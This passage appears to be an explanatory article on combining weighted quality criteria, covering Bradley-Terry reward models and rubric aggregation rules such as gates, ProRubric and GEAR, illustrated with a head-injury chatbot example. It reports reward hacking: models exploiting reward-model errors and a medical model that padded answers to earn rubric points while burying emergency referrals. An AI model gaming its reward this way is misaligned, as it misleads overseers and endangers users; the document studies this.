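# Combining several quality criteria when evaluators weight them differently

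## What are criteria, weights and verdicts?

Multi-criteria evaluation means judging something separately in several respects, then combining the results into one overall judgment. Teachers do this when they mark an essay for argument and style, and governments do it when they choose between sites for a waste store. AI developers do it on a very large scale, because they train chatbots partly on judgments of which of two answers is better, and an answer can be better in one respect and worse in another.

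Two people can judge two answers on accuracy and clarity, agree on how accurate and clear each one is, and still disagree about which is better. One cares more about accuracy and the other about clarity, so rereading the answers will not settle their disagreement.

An *evaluator* is a person or AI model that judges items. A *criterion* is one aspect of an item that the evaluator judges, such as accuracy, and a *criterion score* is the number an item gets on one criterion. The *verdict* is the overall judgment, either of a single item or of which of two items is better. The *combining rule* is how the evaluator gets from the criterion scores to the verdict.

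### Two responses, two verdicts

Suppose a chatbot writes two responses to the same question, and two evaluators score each response out of 10 for accuracy and for clarity. The evaluators agree on every score, but one puts more weight on accuracy and the other on clarity.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 9 | 5 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
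| Response B | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | 7.8 |

The accuracy-minded evaluator prefers A and the clarity-minded evaluator prefers B. Both of them use a *weighted sum*: multiply each criterion score by the weight on that criterion, then add up the products. With n criteria, the overall score of an item is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where s₁ is the item's score on the first criterion and w₁ is that criterion's *weight*, the amount that one point on it adds to the total. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, describe this as the most common model in multi-objective decision analysis, the field that studies such choices. It is also the usual way to train a language model on several rewards at once, according to *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026).

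A leads by 3 points on accuracy and trails by 4 on clarity. If w is the weight on accuracy and 1 − w the weight on clarity, A wins when 3w is greater than 4(1 − w), or when w is greater than 4/7 (about 0.57). At exactly 4/7 the two responses tie. Evaluators who set w at 0.56 and 0.58 therefore disagree about this pair despite their nearly identical weights, while evaluators at 0.6 and 0.95 agree.

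Some comparisons have the same verdict under any positive weights. If response C scores 8 on accuracy and 4 on clarity, A beats it on both, so no set of positive weights can put C ahead. A *dominates* C, meaning it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The UK government's manual *Multi-criteria analysis* warns that dominance is rare in practice. In its worked example, only one of the seven toasters on a family's shortlist is dominated by another.

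A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, but some other rules do not. For example, an evaluator might reject any response that scores below 6 on clarity, in which case A fails however accurate it is. The manual suggests setting minimum levels like this when good performance on other criteria cannot compensate for a low score. Disagreeing over such a minimum is much like disagreeing over weights, because below it one evaluator gives extra accuracy no value.

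The weighted sum also assumes what the manual calls mutual preference independence, which means that the evaluator can score an item on each criterion without knowing its scores on the others. The manual uses trifle as an example of where this assumption fails. How much someone enjoys a trifle depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge, so adding up the amounts of each gives the wrong ranking. The assumption could plausibly fail for chatbot answers too, because clarity is a merit in a correct answer but may only make the error in a false one more convincing.

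Still, a plain sum can track people's overall verdicts quite closely. For *SpeechCritic* (2026), raters compared pairs of speech samples on five criteria and also said which sample they preferred overall. An equal-weight sum of the five criteria predicted the overall preference in 93.0% of the English–Japanese comparisons, and a more flexible statistical model did no better. The sum predicted the preference in 82.6% of the English–Spanish comparisons, where the raters agreed with each other less. These predictions used the pooled votes of several raters, so they show little about any one rater's weights.

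### A weight means nothing without its scale

The statement "Accuracy matters more to me than clarity" does not fix the numerical weights, because they also depend on the scale used for each criterion. Suppose the accuracy-minded evaluator starts marking clarity out of 100 instead of out of 10. A's clarity score becomes 50 and B's becomes 90. With the old weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A now totals 21.3 and B totals 31.2, so the verdict flips even though the evaluator's opinions have not changed. To restore the old verdicts, the weight on clarity has to fall from 0.3 to 0.03.

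A criterion's effect on the total depends on the spread of its scores as well as the length of its scale. If clarity scores vary over 2 points and accuracy scores over 10, then with equal weights, going from the worst accuracy score to the best adds five times as much to the total as going from the worst clarity score to the best. In practice, accuracy then determines most of the comparisons, even though the weights are equal.

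Parnell and Trainor object to eliciting weights by asking "How much do you prefer this measure to that one?" They write that the question is inadequately defined and that weights expressing importance alone have no mathematical definition. They recommend *swing weights*, where the evaluator pictures each criterion moving from its worst level to its best and compares how much those moves matter. If the range of a criterion shrinks, its weight should shrink too.

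In the UK manual's example of a family choosing a toaster, the father cares most about even toasting. His daughter points out that every toaster on the shortlist already toasts better than average, so the remaining difference is small, and evenness ends up with half the weight of price. Similarly, safety can be important and still get a lower weight than maintenance costs if all the options are about equally safe but differ a lot in upkeep.

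People who publish rankings often fail to give each component the influence they intended. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, 2013) examined five composite indicators, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two well-known university league tables. In many cases, a component's declared importance was very different from its actual influence on the result. This happens because some components vary more than others and some move together. Because of these correlations, there was often no set of weights that would have produced the importance the developers had announced.

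The same thing happens in AI training. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained small language models on mathematics problems without an answer key, using two rewards computed from the model's own output. One reward was the share of the model's sampled answers that matched a given answer, a number between 0 and 1. The other measured the model's confidence as it wrote, on a scale that depends on the size of its vocabulary. When the researchers combined the two without putting them on a common scale, confidence had roughly ten times as much effect on the training as agreement did. To correct this, they subtracted each reward's average over a group of answers, divided by its standard deviation, and then gave each reward a weight of 0.5.

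### Four sources of disagreement

Different weights are only one reason why two evaluators might give opposite verdicts on A and B.

Two evaluators may be using different criteria. One might judge accuracy and clarity, while the other also asks whether the response is safe to follow. A shared word can hide the difference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the human judgments used in AI training, gives the example of "helpful", which one person takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Testing whether people give the same answers when asked again will not reveal this, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently.

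Evaluators may agree on the criteria and still give different scores. If the clarity-minded evaluator's colleague spots an error in A and lowers its accuracy from 9 to 5, A drops to 5.0 even with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and B wins. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of how people and AI models mark student answers, human raters disagreed about a yes-or-no criterion for economic argument, possibly because they had different standards for a "yes". They agreed more on total scores than on some of the single criteria, so such differences can partly cancel out in the sum. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found substantial disagreement between AI models that were each fairly steady in their own safety scores, and concluded that the models do not share one definition of safety. That could equally count as a difference in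 criteria, since the line between differing scores and differing criteria is not always sharp.

Evaluators can also use the same criteria and give the same scores but weight the criteria differently, as in the table. This also happens in practice. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that readers of short stories often disagreed because they prioritized different qualities, for instance clear narration over emotional immediacy.

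Finally, an evaluator may apply their weights inconsistently. Someone who gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday will choose A and then B. A standard way to measure this is to fit a formula that predicts an evaluator's verdicts from the criterion scores. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) divide the variation in the verdicts into the part the formula explains, which reflects consistent use of the information, and a remainder, which they treat as inconsistency. The remainder probably overstates inconsistency, because it also includes the effect of any criterion the analyst left out of the formula.

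Inconsistent evaluators can change the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from a set of harm ratings, the majority's classification changed for 18.6% of the prompts. But consistent evaluators also disagree with each other. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), AI judges repeated their own verdicts 86% of the time and agreed with other judges 76% of the time. The gap was much wider in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which covered 2,160 attempts by AI agents at customer-service tasks. An AI judge that saw the same attempt twice gave the same verdict in 98.2% of cases but matched the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2%. Random inconsistency can't explain most of that disagreement, though the agreement rates alone don't show whether the cause is the criteria, the scores or the weights.

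A list of verdicts alone is not enough to tell the four sources apart. Asking evaluators for criterion scores reveals differences in scoring, and asking them the same question twice reveals inconsistency. Evaluators with different weights can also reach the same verdict. The accuracy-minded and the clarity-minded evaluator both prefer A to C, so anyone who saw only that comparison would have no reason to think their weights differ.

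### How verdicts train an AI model

The standard data for teaching a chatbot what people prefer consist almost entirely of verdicts. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual procedure for the method it is named after, RLHF for short. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They show evaluators two responses to the same prompt and record which one each evaluator prefers. The evaluators are often people but can also be other AI models. The developers then use these choices to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward.

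The link between rewards and choices is usually the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, the probability that an evaluator prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. If the rewards were the totals in the table, A's lead of 0.9 under the accuracy-minded weights would give a 71% chance of choosing A. Under the clarity-minded weights, A trails by 1.2, so the chance would be 23%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. For each comparison, it reduces −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), which is large when the model gives the rejected response the higher reward.

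The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding 100 to every reward would not change any prediction, so a reward of 7.8 means nothing by itself. Doubling every reward would increase a lead of 0.9 to 1.8 and raise the predicted probability from 71% to 86%. The size of the gap therefore reflects how consistently the evaluators in the data chose one option over the other.

The reward model then replaces the evaluators. It scores the language model's responses to new prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, because the reward only approximates what people want, and a language model optimized too strongly for it learns to exploit the reward model's errors. Lambert notes that RLHF is now just one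 part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text, and some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

The evaluators never state their weights in this procedure. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the reward stands for whatever aspects of a response they were using. If both evaluators in the example judge A and B, the data contain one vote for each response and no record of the reasons. Developers can keep the criteria visible by scoring each one separately, for instance with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with points attached. But somebody then has to decide how many points each criterion is worth.

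## How do reward models turn several criteria into one score?

An AI judge can score each criterion in a rubric separately, but reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each response. Researchers have tried many rules for combining the scores, and the choice of rule can change which response gets the highest reward.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they hit their head yesterday and now have a bad headache and keep vomiting. The chatbot writes three responses. The *wait-and-see* response mentions the risk of bleeding but tells the user to rest and have a friend drive them to the hospital if they are no better tomorrow. The *painkiller* response tells them to go to the emergency department at once but suggests taking ibuprofen first, which can make bleeding worse. The *terse* response only tells them to go to the emergency department now. An AI judge checks the three responses against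 a rubric with five criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Wait-and-see | Painkiller | Terse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the user to the emergency department now | 1.0 | fail | pass | pass |
| Explains that vomiting after a head injury can be a sign of bleeding | 0.7 | pass | pass | fail |
| Tells the user not to drive themselves | 0.7 | pass | fail | fail |
| Lists what to tell the doctors | 0.3 | pass | pass | fail |
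| Avoids recommending painkillers that can worsen bleeding | 0.9 | pass | fail | pass |

### The weighted sum

Most rubric rewards are weighted sums. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained language models on medical and scientific questions with the reward

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where c₁ is 1 if the response satisfies the first criterion and 0 if it does not, and w₁ is that criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and a prompt with twenty. The researchers call this *explicit aggregation*.

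The points in the table add up to 3.6. The wait-and-see response gets the highest reward, 2.6/3.6, or 0.72, even though it is the only response that leaves a possibly bleeding patient at home. The painkiller response gets 2.0/3.6, or 0.56, and the terse response gets 1.9/3.6, or 0.53.

### Where the weights come from

The points follow a scheme that Gunjal and colleagues set by hand. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A response earns the Pitfall points by avoiding the error described. Other weights would fit the same labels and could change which response wins. If Essential were worth 1.8, for example, the terse response would beat the wait-and-see response, because the emergency criterion would outweigh the three criteria, worth 1.7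 together, that only the wait-and-see response passes.

Developers can also estimate the weights from data. If evaluators have compared many pairs of responses, and the responses also have criterion scores, developers can use the weighted sum of those scores as the reward in the Bradley-Terry model and find the weights that best predict the evaluators' choices. Fitting a single set of weights combines everyone's choices, so finding each person's weights requires a separate fit for each person or a more elaborate model.

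Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, considered it too rigid to use the same weights for every prompt, since safety should count for a lot when a prompt could easily trigger a dangerous answer and for little when it asks for help with mathematics. Their reward model, ArmoRM, predicted scores on 19 criteria, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small *gating network* then took the model's internal representation of the prompt and produced non-negative weights that add up to 1. The researchers trained the gating network on preference comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss.

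They also corrected for length, because most of the criterion scores rose with verbosity. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each score, just large enough to remove the correlation. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of reward models. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model that supplied its underlying network scored 83.6, and a model with 340 billion parameters, over 40 times as many as ArmoRM, scored 89.3. These were leading results in 2024. Unlike an ordinary reward model, ArmoRM also lets developers see the weights it uses for any prompt.

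Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, computed weights from the criterion scores alone. They had a language model rate the responses in about 70,000 pairs on ten safety rules. For each rule they then calculated the *entropy* of the ratings, which is low when most ratings are the same and high when they spread evenly over the scale. The weight of rule k is

wₖ = e^(−Hₖ/τ) / (e^(−H₁/τ) + … + e^(−Hₙ/τ))

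where Hₖ is the rule's entropy and τ, normally 2, controls how much high entropy lowers the weight. Ratings that spread evenly over five levels have an entropy of 1.61. If nine responses in ten get one rating and the rest get another, the entropy is 0.33. With only these two rules, the weights would be 0.34 and 0.66.

The justification is that high-entropy rules were worse at picking the response people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 in one dataset and −0.96 in another. Li and colleagues also prove that a Bradley-Terry fit starting with weights near zero gives almost no weight to a rule that does not rate preferred responses above rejected ones. But a high-entropy rule can still be informative. A rule that gave every preferred response a 5 and every rejected response a 1 would always pick the preferred response, yet its entropy would be 0.69, more than double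 that of the nine-in-ten rule. The method therefore depends on a correlation across ten rules. Its weights also reflect how well a rule predicts people's choices, which can differ from how much the rule matters.

Weights can also change during training. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shifts weight away from criteria that the model already satisfies. It estimates how far the model's better responses satisfy each criterion, as a fraction P between 0 and 1, and multiplies the criterion's starting weight by roughly (1 − P)². A criterion at 90% keeps 1% of its weight and one at 50% keeps 25%, before a rescaling restores the original total. With equal starting weights for the criteria, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 45.7 on six benchmarks. Training with fixed weights gave averages about two points lower, whether the weights were equal (43.5) or chosen by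 GPT-4o (43.3).

### One grade for the whole rubric

A developer who does not want to choose weights can give an AI judge the whole rubric and ask for a single grade. Gunjal and colleagues call this *implicit aggregation*. Their judge received the criteria with importance labels and rated each response from 1 to 10. Models trained on these grades did best overall. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, they scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on grades from a judge without a rubric. The researchers wrote that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle", but an explicit sum has the advantage that anyone can inspect and change the weights.

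A judge who gives a single grade decides how to weight the criteria. Two judges could agree on every pass and fail in the table and still rank the terse response differently. One might put it first because it gets the urgent decision right, and the other might put it last because it explains nothing. Their grades would reflect different weights on the emergency criterion relative to the rest, and nobody would have written those weights down.

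### When easy criteria make up for a critical one

The wait-and-see response gets the highest weighted sum because its scores on the other criteria make up for its one serious failure. This is called *compensation*. It is more harmful in training than in a single comparison, because a model that generates thousands of responses can learn which points are easiest to get.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how training on medical rubrics with a weighted sum affected a 4-billion-parameter model. *Coverage* was the model's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, the kind of score the training was meant to raise. *Appropriateness* was its score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

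Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the response should not bury the referral in text. Two AI judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

The researchers explain this by how easy each point is to earn. A reminder to drink water and a correct decision about urgency add the same amount to the reward if they carry the same weight, but the reminder is much easier to produce. This incentive was visible before any training, when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed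 it.

Changing the weights did not solve the problem, as appropriateness was then 25.3. Making the answers 42% shorter brought it to only 27.1. Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers could not fully explain this increase.

The rule for combining scores seems to matter much less when the responses are fixed. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four rules on existing pairs of responses, keeping the criteria and their scores the same. The rules differed in their weights and in whether they grouped the criteria into a hierarchy. A flat weighted sum picked the better response about 73% of the time with either of two AI judges. The other rules' accuracy differed from this by −1.67 to +0.27 percentage points.

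The two findings are compatible. A fixed set of responses may contain few cases where the rules disagree, while training steers a model towards the responses that its particular rule scores too highly. Two rules can also each be right 73% of the time but wrong about different pairs.

### Gates and conjunctions

The most direct way to stop compensation is a *gate*, which cancels the whole reward if a response fails an essential criterion:

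r = g × (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ), with g = 0 if any essential criterion fails and g = 1 otherwise

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a gate of this kind to train a model that answers questions about images. The gate closes if one essential criterion scores below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly satisfied. With one set of training data, the model averaged 77.7 across 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4 when training checked only the final answer. That gain cannot be credited to the gate alone, because the system also changed how the judge checked each criterion.

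If the emergency criterion is a gate, the wait-and-see response drops from first place to a score of 0, and the painkiller response wins with 0.56. If avoiding ibuprofen is also a gate, the painkiller response drops to 0 too, and the terse response wins. The points are the same in both cases, so the winner depends on which criteria the rubric's author chooses as gates.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a less sweeping rule, ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A group earns its combined weight if the response passes every criterion in it, and nothing otherwise:

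r = (W₁g₁ + … + Wₘgₘ) / (W₁ + … + Wₘ)

where W₁ is the total weight of the first group and g₁ is 1 only if all its criteria hold. Suppose the emergency and painkiller criteria form a "what to do now" group worth 1.9 points, and the other three form a "supporting information" group worth 1.7. The terse response passes the first group and gets 0.53. The wait-and-see response passes the second and gets 0.47. The painkiller response fails one criterion in each and gets 0.

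When a group of criteria earns its reward only if all of them pass, the value of improving one criterion depends on the others. If criteria pass or fail independently, making one more likely to pass raises the expected reward in proportion to the chance that the rest of its group passes. In a group of three where the other two each pass half the time, moving the third from certain failure to certain success adds a quarter of the group's weight to the expected reward. A model therefore gains little from meeting an easy criterion when the rest of its group is unlikely to pass.

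ProRubric also adds a *failure clause* to each group, which cancels the group's credit if, for example, the response delays urgent care. This covers errors that no criterion mentions. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test to an answer raised the reward by 0.3 points under the ordinary sum and lowered it by 5.8 points under ProRubric.

The researchers trained the same model with several rules.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
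|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Regrouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Partial credit and a single overall grade did about as well as all-or-nothing groups, so strictness was apparently not what helped. These rules all avoid rewarding each criterion separately, but none fully restored appropriateness. ProRubric still adds up the scores of its groups, so longer answers continued to earn more, and the model trained with it averaged 9,800 characters per response, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. An AI model assigned the appropriateness scores, so they are only a stand-in for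 physicians' judgment.

Other experiments count against hard gates. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, with the 7-billion-parameter model, an equal-weight sum averaged 43.5, a rule based on the lowest criterion score averaged 40.6, and a rule that let certain failures veto a response averaged 40.2. The order was the same for the two larger models.

One probable reason is that judges make mistakes, and with a gate a single mistaken "fail" is enough to reject a good response. Ties are another problem, because these experiments used training algorithms that compare several responses to the same prompt and learn only from the differences in reward. When ProRubric put all its criteria into one group, every response got the same reward in about two thirds of the sets, so the model could learn nothing from them.

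Some researchers limit how much a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another, without setting a cutoff. *MatrixReward* (2026) describes a rule that rewards a response according to how far its weighted criterion scores are from an ideal profile and from a worst profile. A sum treats a shortfall of 0.6 on one criterion the same as shortfalls of 0.3 on each of two criteria, but straight-line distance puts the first response 0.6 from the ideal and the second only 0.42. In one example from the paper, a weighted sum gives one response the higher score, 0.670 to 0.623, while the distance rule with identical weights gives the other the higher score, 0.669 to 0.607. Models trained with the distance rule averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 59.8 for the weighted sum.

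Combining rewards by methods other than addition is older than rubric training. In *Reward Model Aggregation*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues combined several reward models with logical operations. They reported better results than with traditional methods, and stressed the importance of choosing suitable reference values for the rewards.

### Criteria that depend on each other

Telling the user not to drive to the hospital is of little use if the response also tells them to stay at home, but a weighted sum still awards the 0.7 points for that advice. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a rule called GEAR to prevent this. Before training, a language model draws a graph for each rubric of which criteria depend on others. A *prerequisite* link means that one criterion deserves full credit only if another holds. An *activation* link means that a criterion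 applies only in certain circumstances. For example, a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer applies only to responses that give medical advice.

GEAR starts with the judge's estimate pᵢ that criterion i holds and adjusts it for every criterion j that it depends on:

qᵢ = pᵢ × Π [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ]

The symbol Π means that the brackets for all such criteria are multiplied together, and λ is the share of credit that remains when criterion j fails. The researchers set λ at 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for activation links. The reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted values, which equals the ordinary weighted sum if every λ is 1. If every λ is 0 and scores are pass-or-fail, the formula becomes a hard gate, so a dependent criterion earns credit only when every criterion it depends on passes.

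In the example, the driving advice and the list for the doctors both depend on sending the user to hospital. If both links are strong, the wait-and-see response keeps only 0.2 of the 1.0 points it earned for them. Its total falls from 2.6 to 1.8 and its reward from 0.72 to 0.50, just below that of the terse response. The painkiller response has the highest reward, 0.56.

Lv and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each rule. Across three benchmarks in medicine, writing and law, the model averaged 72.6 with GEAR, 66.4 with the weighted sum and 64.0 with hard gating. When the links in GEAR's graph were shuffled, the model scored slightly below the weighted sum on the medical benchmark, so the links had to be correct. In a blind evaluation of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred GEAR's response to the weighted sum's in 73% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But GEAR can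 only reduce a criterion's credit, so it cannot represent cases where meeting either of two criteria is enough.

*Rubric Response Theory* takes a different approach, in which criteria are evidence about a single underlying quality. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrowed it from the statistics of educational testing, where a student's answers are evidence of ability and some questions reveal more than others. The probability that a response of quality z passes criterion j is

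P(pass) = F(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

where F rises from 0 to 1. The *difficulty* bⱼ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing. The *discrimination* aⱼ determines how sharply that chance rises with quality. A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and the reward is the quality that best explains the whole pattern of passes and fails, given a prior assumption that most responses are near average.

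Suppose two criteria both have discrimination 1, but one is moderate, with difficulty 0, and the other is hard, with difficulty 2. One response passes only the moderate criterion, and another passes only the hard one. A sum with equal weights gives them the same score. If F is the cumulative normal curve, which Yazdani and colleagues use, and quality has a standard normal prior, the estimated quality is 0.43 for the first response and 0.61 for the second. If F is the logistic curve, the responses tie, because ranking by estimated quality is then equivalent to ranking by a weighted sum with the discriminations as weights. Yazdani and colleagues also prove that when criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of points is best at detecting small differences at every level of quality.

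A 4-billion-parameter model satisfied 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria when trained with this reward than with the usual weighted sum. For two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each result came from a single training run, so the evidence for better responses is mixed. By choosing which criteria to judge, the method also matched ordinary training with about half as many requests to the judge.

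The theory assumes that all the criteria measure one shared quality. This is reasonable for a list of steps in a physics derivation, but fits badly when comparing an accurate but unclear response with a clear but inaccurate one, because evaluators can disagree about what counts as quality. As with ENCORE, the weights reflect how informative each criterion is. A criterion that every response passes provides little information about which response is better, however important it is.

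### Equal weights can pull unequally

Some AI judges give each criterion a continuous score instead of a pass or fail. This score is often the log-probability that the judge answers "Yes" when asked whether the response satisfies the criterion, minus the log-probability that it answers "No". *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's *gain* Δₖ as the average score of responses that satisfy it minus the average score of responses that do not. A criterion that the judge finds easy to check might have a gain of 30, while a vaguer one has a gain of 10. The effective weight of a criterion is wₖΔₖ, so with equal weights the clear criterion counts three times as much. This is the same scale problem as before, but here the scale depends on how confident the judge is.

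Fan and colleagues split the difference in reward between two responses, i and j, into three parts:

Rᵢ − Rⱼ = B + G + E

B is the lead i would have over j if every criterion had the average gain, so it depends only on how many more criteria i satisfies. G is the effect of unequal gains, and E is the remaining noise in the judge's scores. Suppose three criteria have gains of 40, 10 and 10, and the reward is their average score. Response i satisfies both low-gain criteria, and response j satisfies only the high-gain one. The average gain is 20, so B is 20/3, or 6.7, in favour of i. G is −13.3. Without noise, j therefore wins by 6.7 although it satisfies fewer criteria.

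Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain made the rankings worse, even though the researchers used the true labels, which would not be available in practice. A small judge model ranked 75.3% of response groups entirely correctly before rescaling and 70.3% after. Dividing a criterion's scores by a small gain corrects their scale but also magnifies their noise. Unequal gains can also help when the better response happens to satisfy the high-gain criteria. The original scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when G favoured the better response and 86.4% when it did not.

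Fan and colleagues instead limited extreme scores by finding a typical low and high score in each group of responses and moving anything outside that range to the nearer end. The share of perfectly ranked groups rose to 77.2%. The difference was larger in training, where a model's score on a writing benchmark rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with the original scores and from 43.3 to 52.2 with the limited ones.

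For these ranking results, Fan and colleagues define the better response as the one that satisfies more criteria, which gives every criterion equal weight. When they used the dataset's official importance weights, accuracy fell in four of ten settings and stayed the same in two, but a target that ignores importance would tend to make importance weights look less accurate.

### Training on criterion scores and overall preferences together

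Developers usually have many overall preferences and few criterion scores, because it is easier to say which response is better than to rate each one in several respects. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one reward model on both. A shared language model turns each response into a list of numbers. From that list, one output predicts an overall reward and another predicts the criterion scores. Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

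L = average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) + average squared error of the predicted criterion scores

The criterion scores and the preferences can cover different responses. According to Zhang and colleagues, the criterion scores make the shared representation sensitive to several kinds of quality, which makes the overall reward harder to exploit. The preferences help place responses correctly when criterion scores are scarce. With the same criterion data, their 7-billion-parameter model outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline.

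The test of the overall reward used prompts unlike those in its training data, with a stronger reward model as the standard of quality. Combining two separately trained models did not reliably work. The combination was worse than an ordinary preference model at picking the best of many responses, because the part that predicted criterion scores was too weak. Joint training beat all the baselines, and the overall reward did about as well alone as when averaged with the criterion scores.

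A theorem partly explains this. Under certain conditions, if a response has overall reward r, the average of its predicted criterion scores is at least cr − ε, where c and ε are constants. A higher overall reward therefore raises the lower bound on the average, but a response with a higher reward can still have a lower average than another response. The theorem also requires the criterion average and the overall preferences to broadly agree. Because the average weights every criterion equally, the guarantee does not cover a preference for much more of one criterion at the expense of another.

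### Every combining rule contains weights

One way to find the weight a rule gives a criterion is to change a response's result on that criterion and see how much the score moves. The wait-and-see response fails only the emergency criterion. If it also sent the user to the emergency department, it would pass every criterion and score 1 under each of the rules below. The last column shows how much that change would add to the score.

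| Rule | Wait-and-see | Painkiller | Terse | Added by the emergency advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Gate on the emergency criterion | 0 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Two all-or-nothing groups | 0.47 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GEAR with two strong prerequisites | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

All four rows use the points from the original rubric, but the same sentence of advice is worth more than three times as much under the gate as under the weighted sum. Like the gate, a weighted sum would rank every response that passes the emergency criterion above every response that fails it if that criterion were worth more than 2.6 points, the total for the other four.

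A criterion's weight is fixed in the weighted sum, but under the other rules it depends on the rest of the response. In the grouped rubric, for example, the emergency advice adds 0.53 to a response that avoids ibuprofen and nothing to one that recommends it. A rule that uses only the lowest criterion score gives that criterion all the weight. Even a judge that gives a single grade has weights in this sense, and a developer can estimate them by editing one part of a response at a time and recording how the grade changes.

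## When do different weights lead to different verdicts?

Suppose two evaluators share the same criteria and criterion scores and both use weighted sums, so that only their weights differ. To compare two items, subtract the second item's score from the first's on each criterion, and call the list of differences d. The first item's lead in the total is then

w·d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

An evaluator prefers the first item if w·d, the weighted sum of the score differences, is positive, and the second if it is negative. For responses A and B, d is (3, −4). An evaluator with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gets 0.9 and prefers A, while one with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 gets −1.2 and prefers B.

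*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that only the differences between scores matter in the linear model that theoretical work on RLHF usually assumes. Two responses that score 9 and 6 on accuracy therefore compare in the same way as two that score 5 and 2. Multiplying all the weights by ten also leaves every ranking unchanged, as *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes, so two evaluators can reach different verdicts only if the ratios between their weights differ.

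### Trade-offs make disagreement possible

If one item dominates another, w·d is positive for any positive weights, so everyone agrees.

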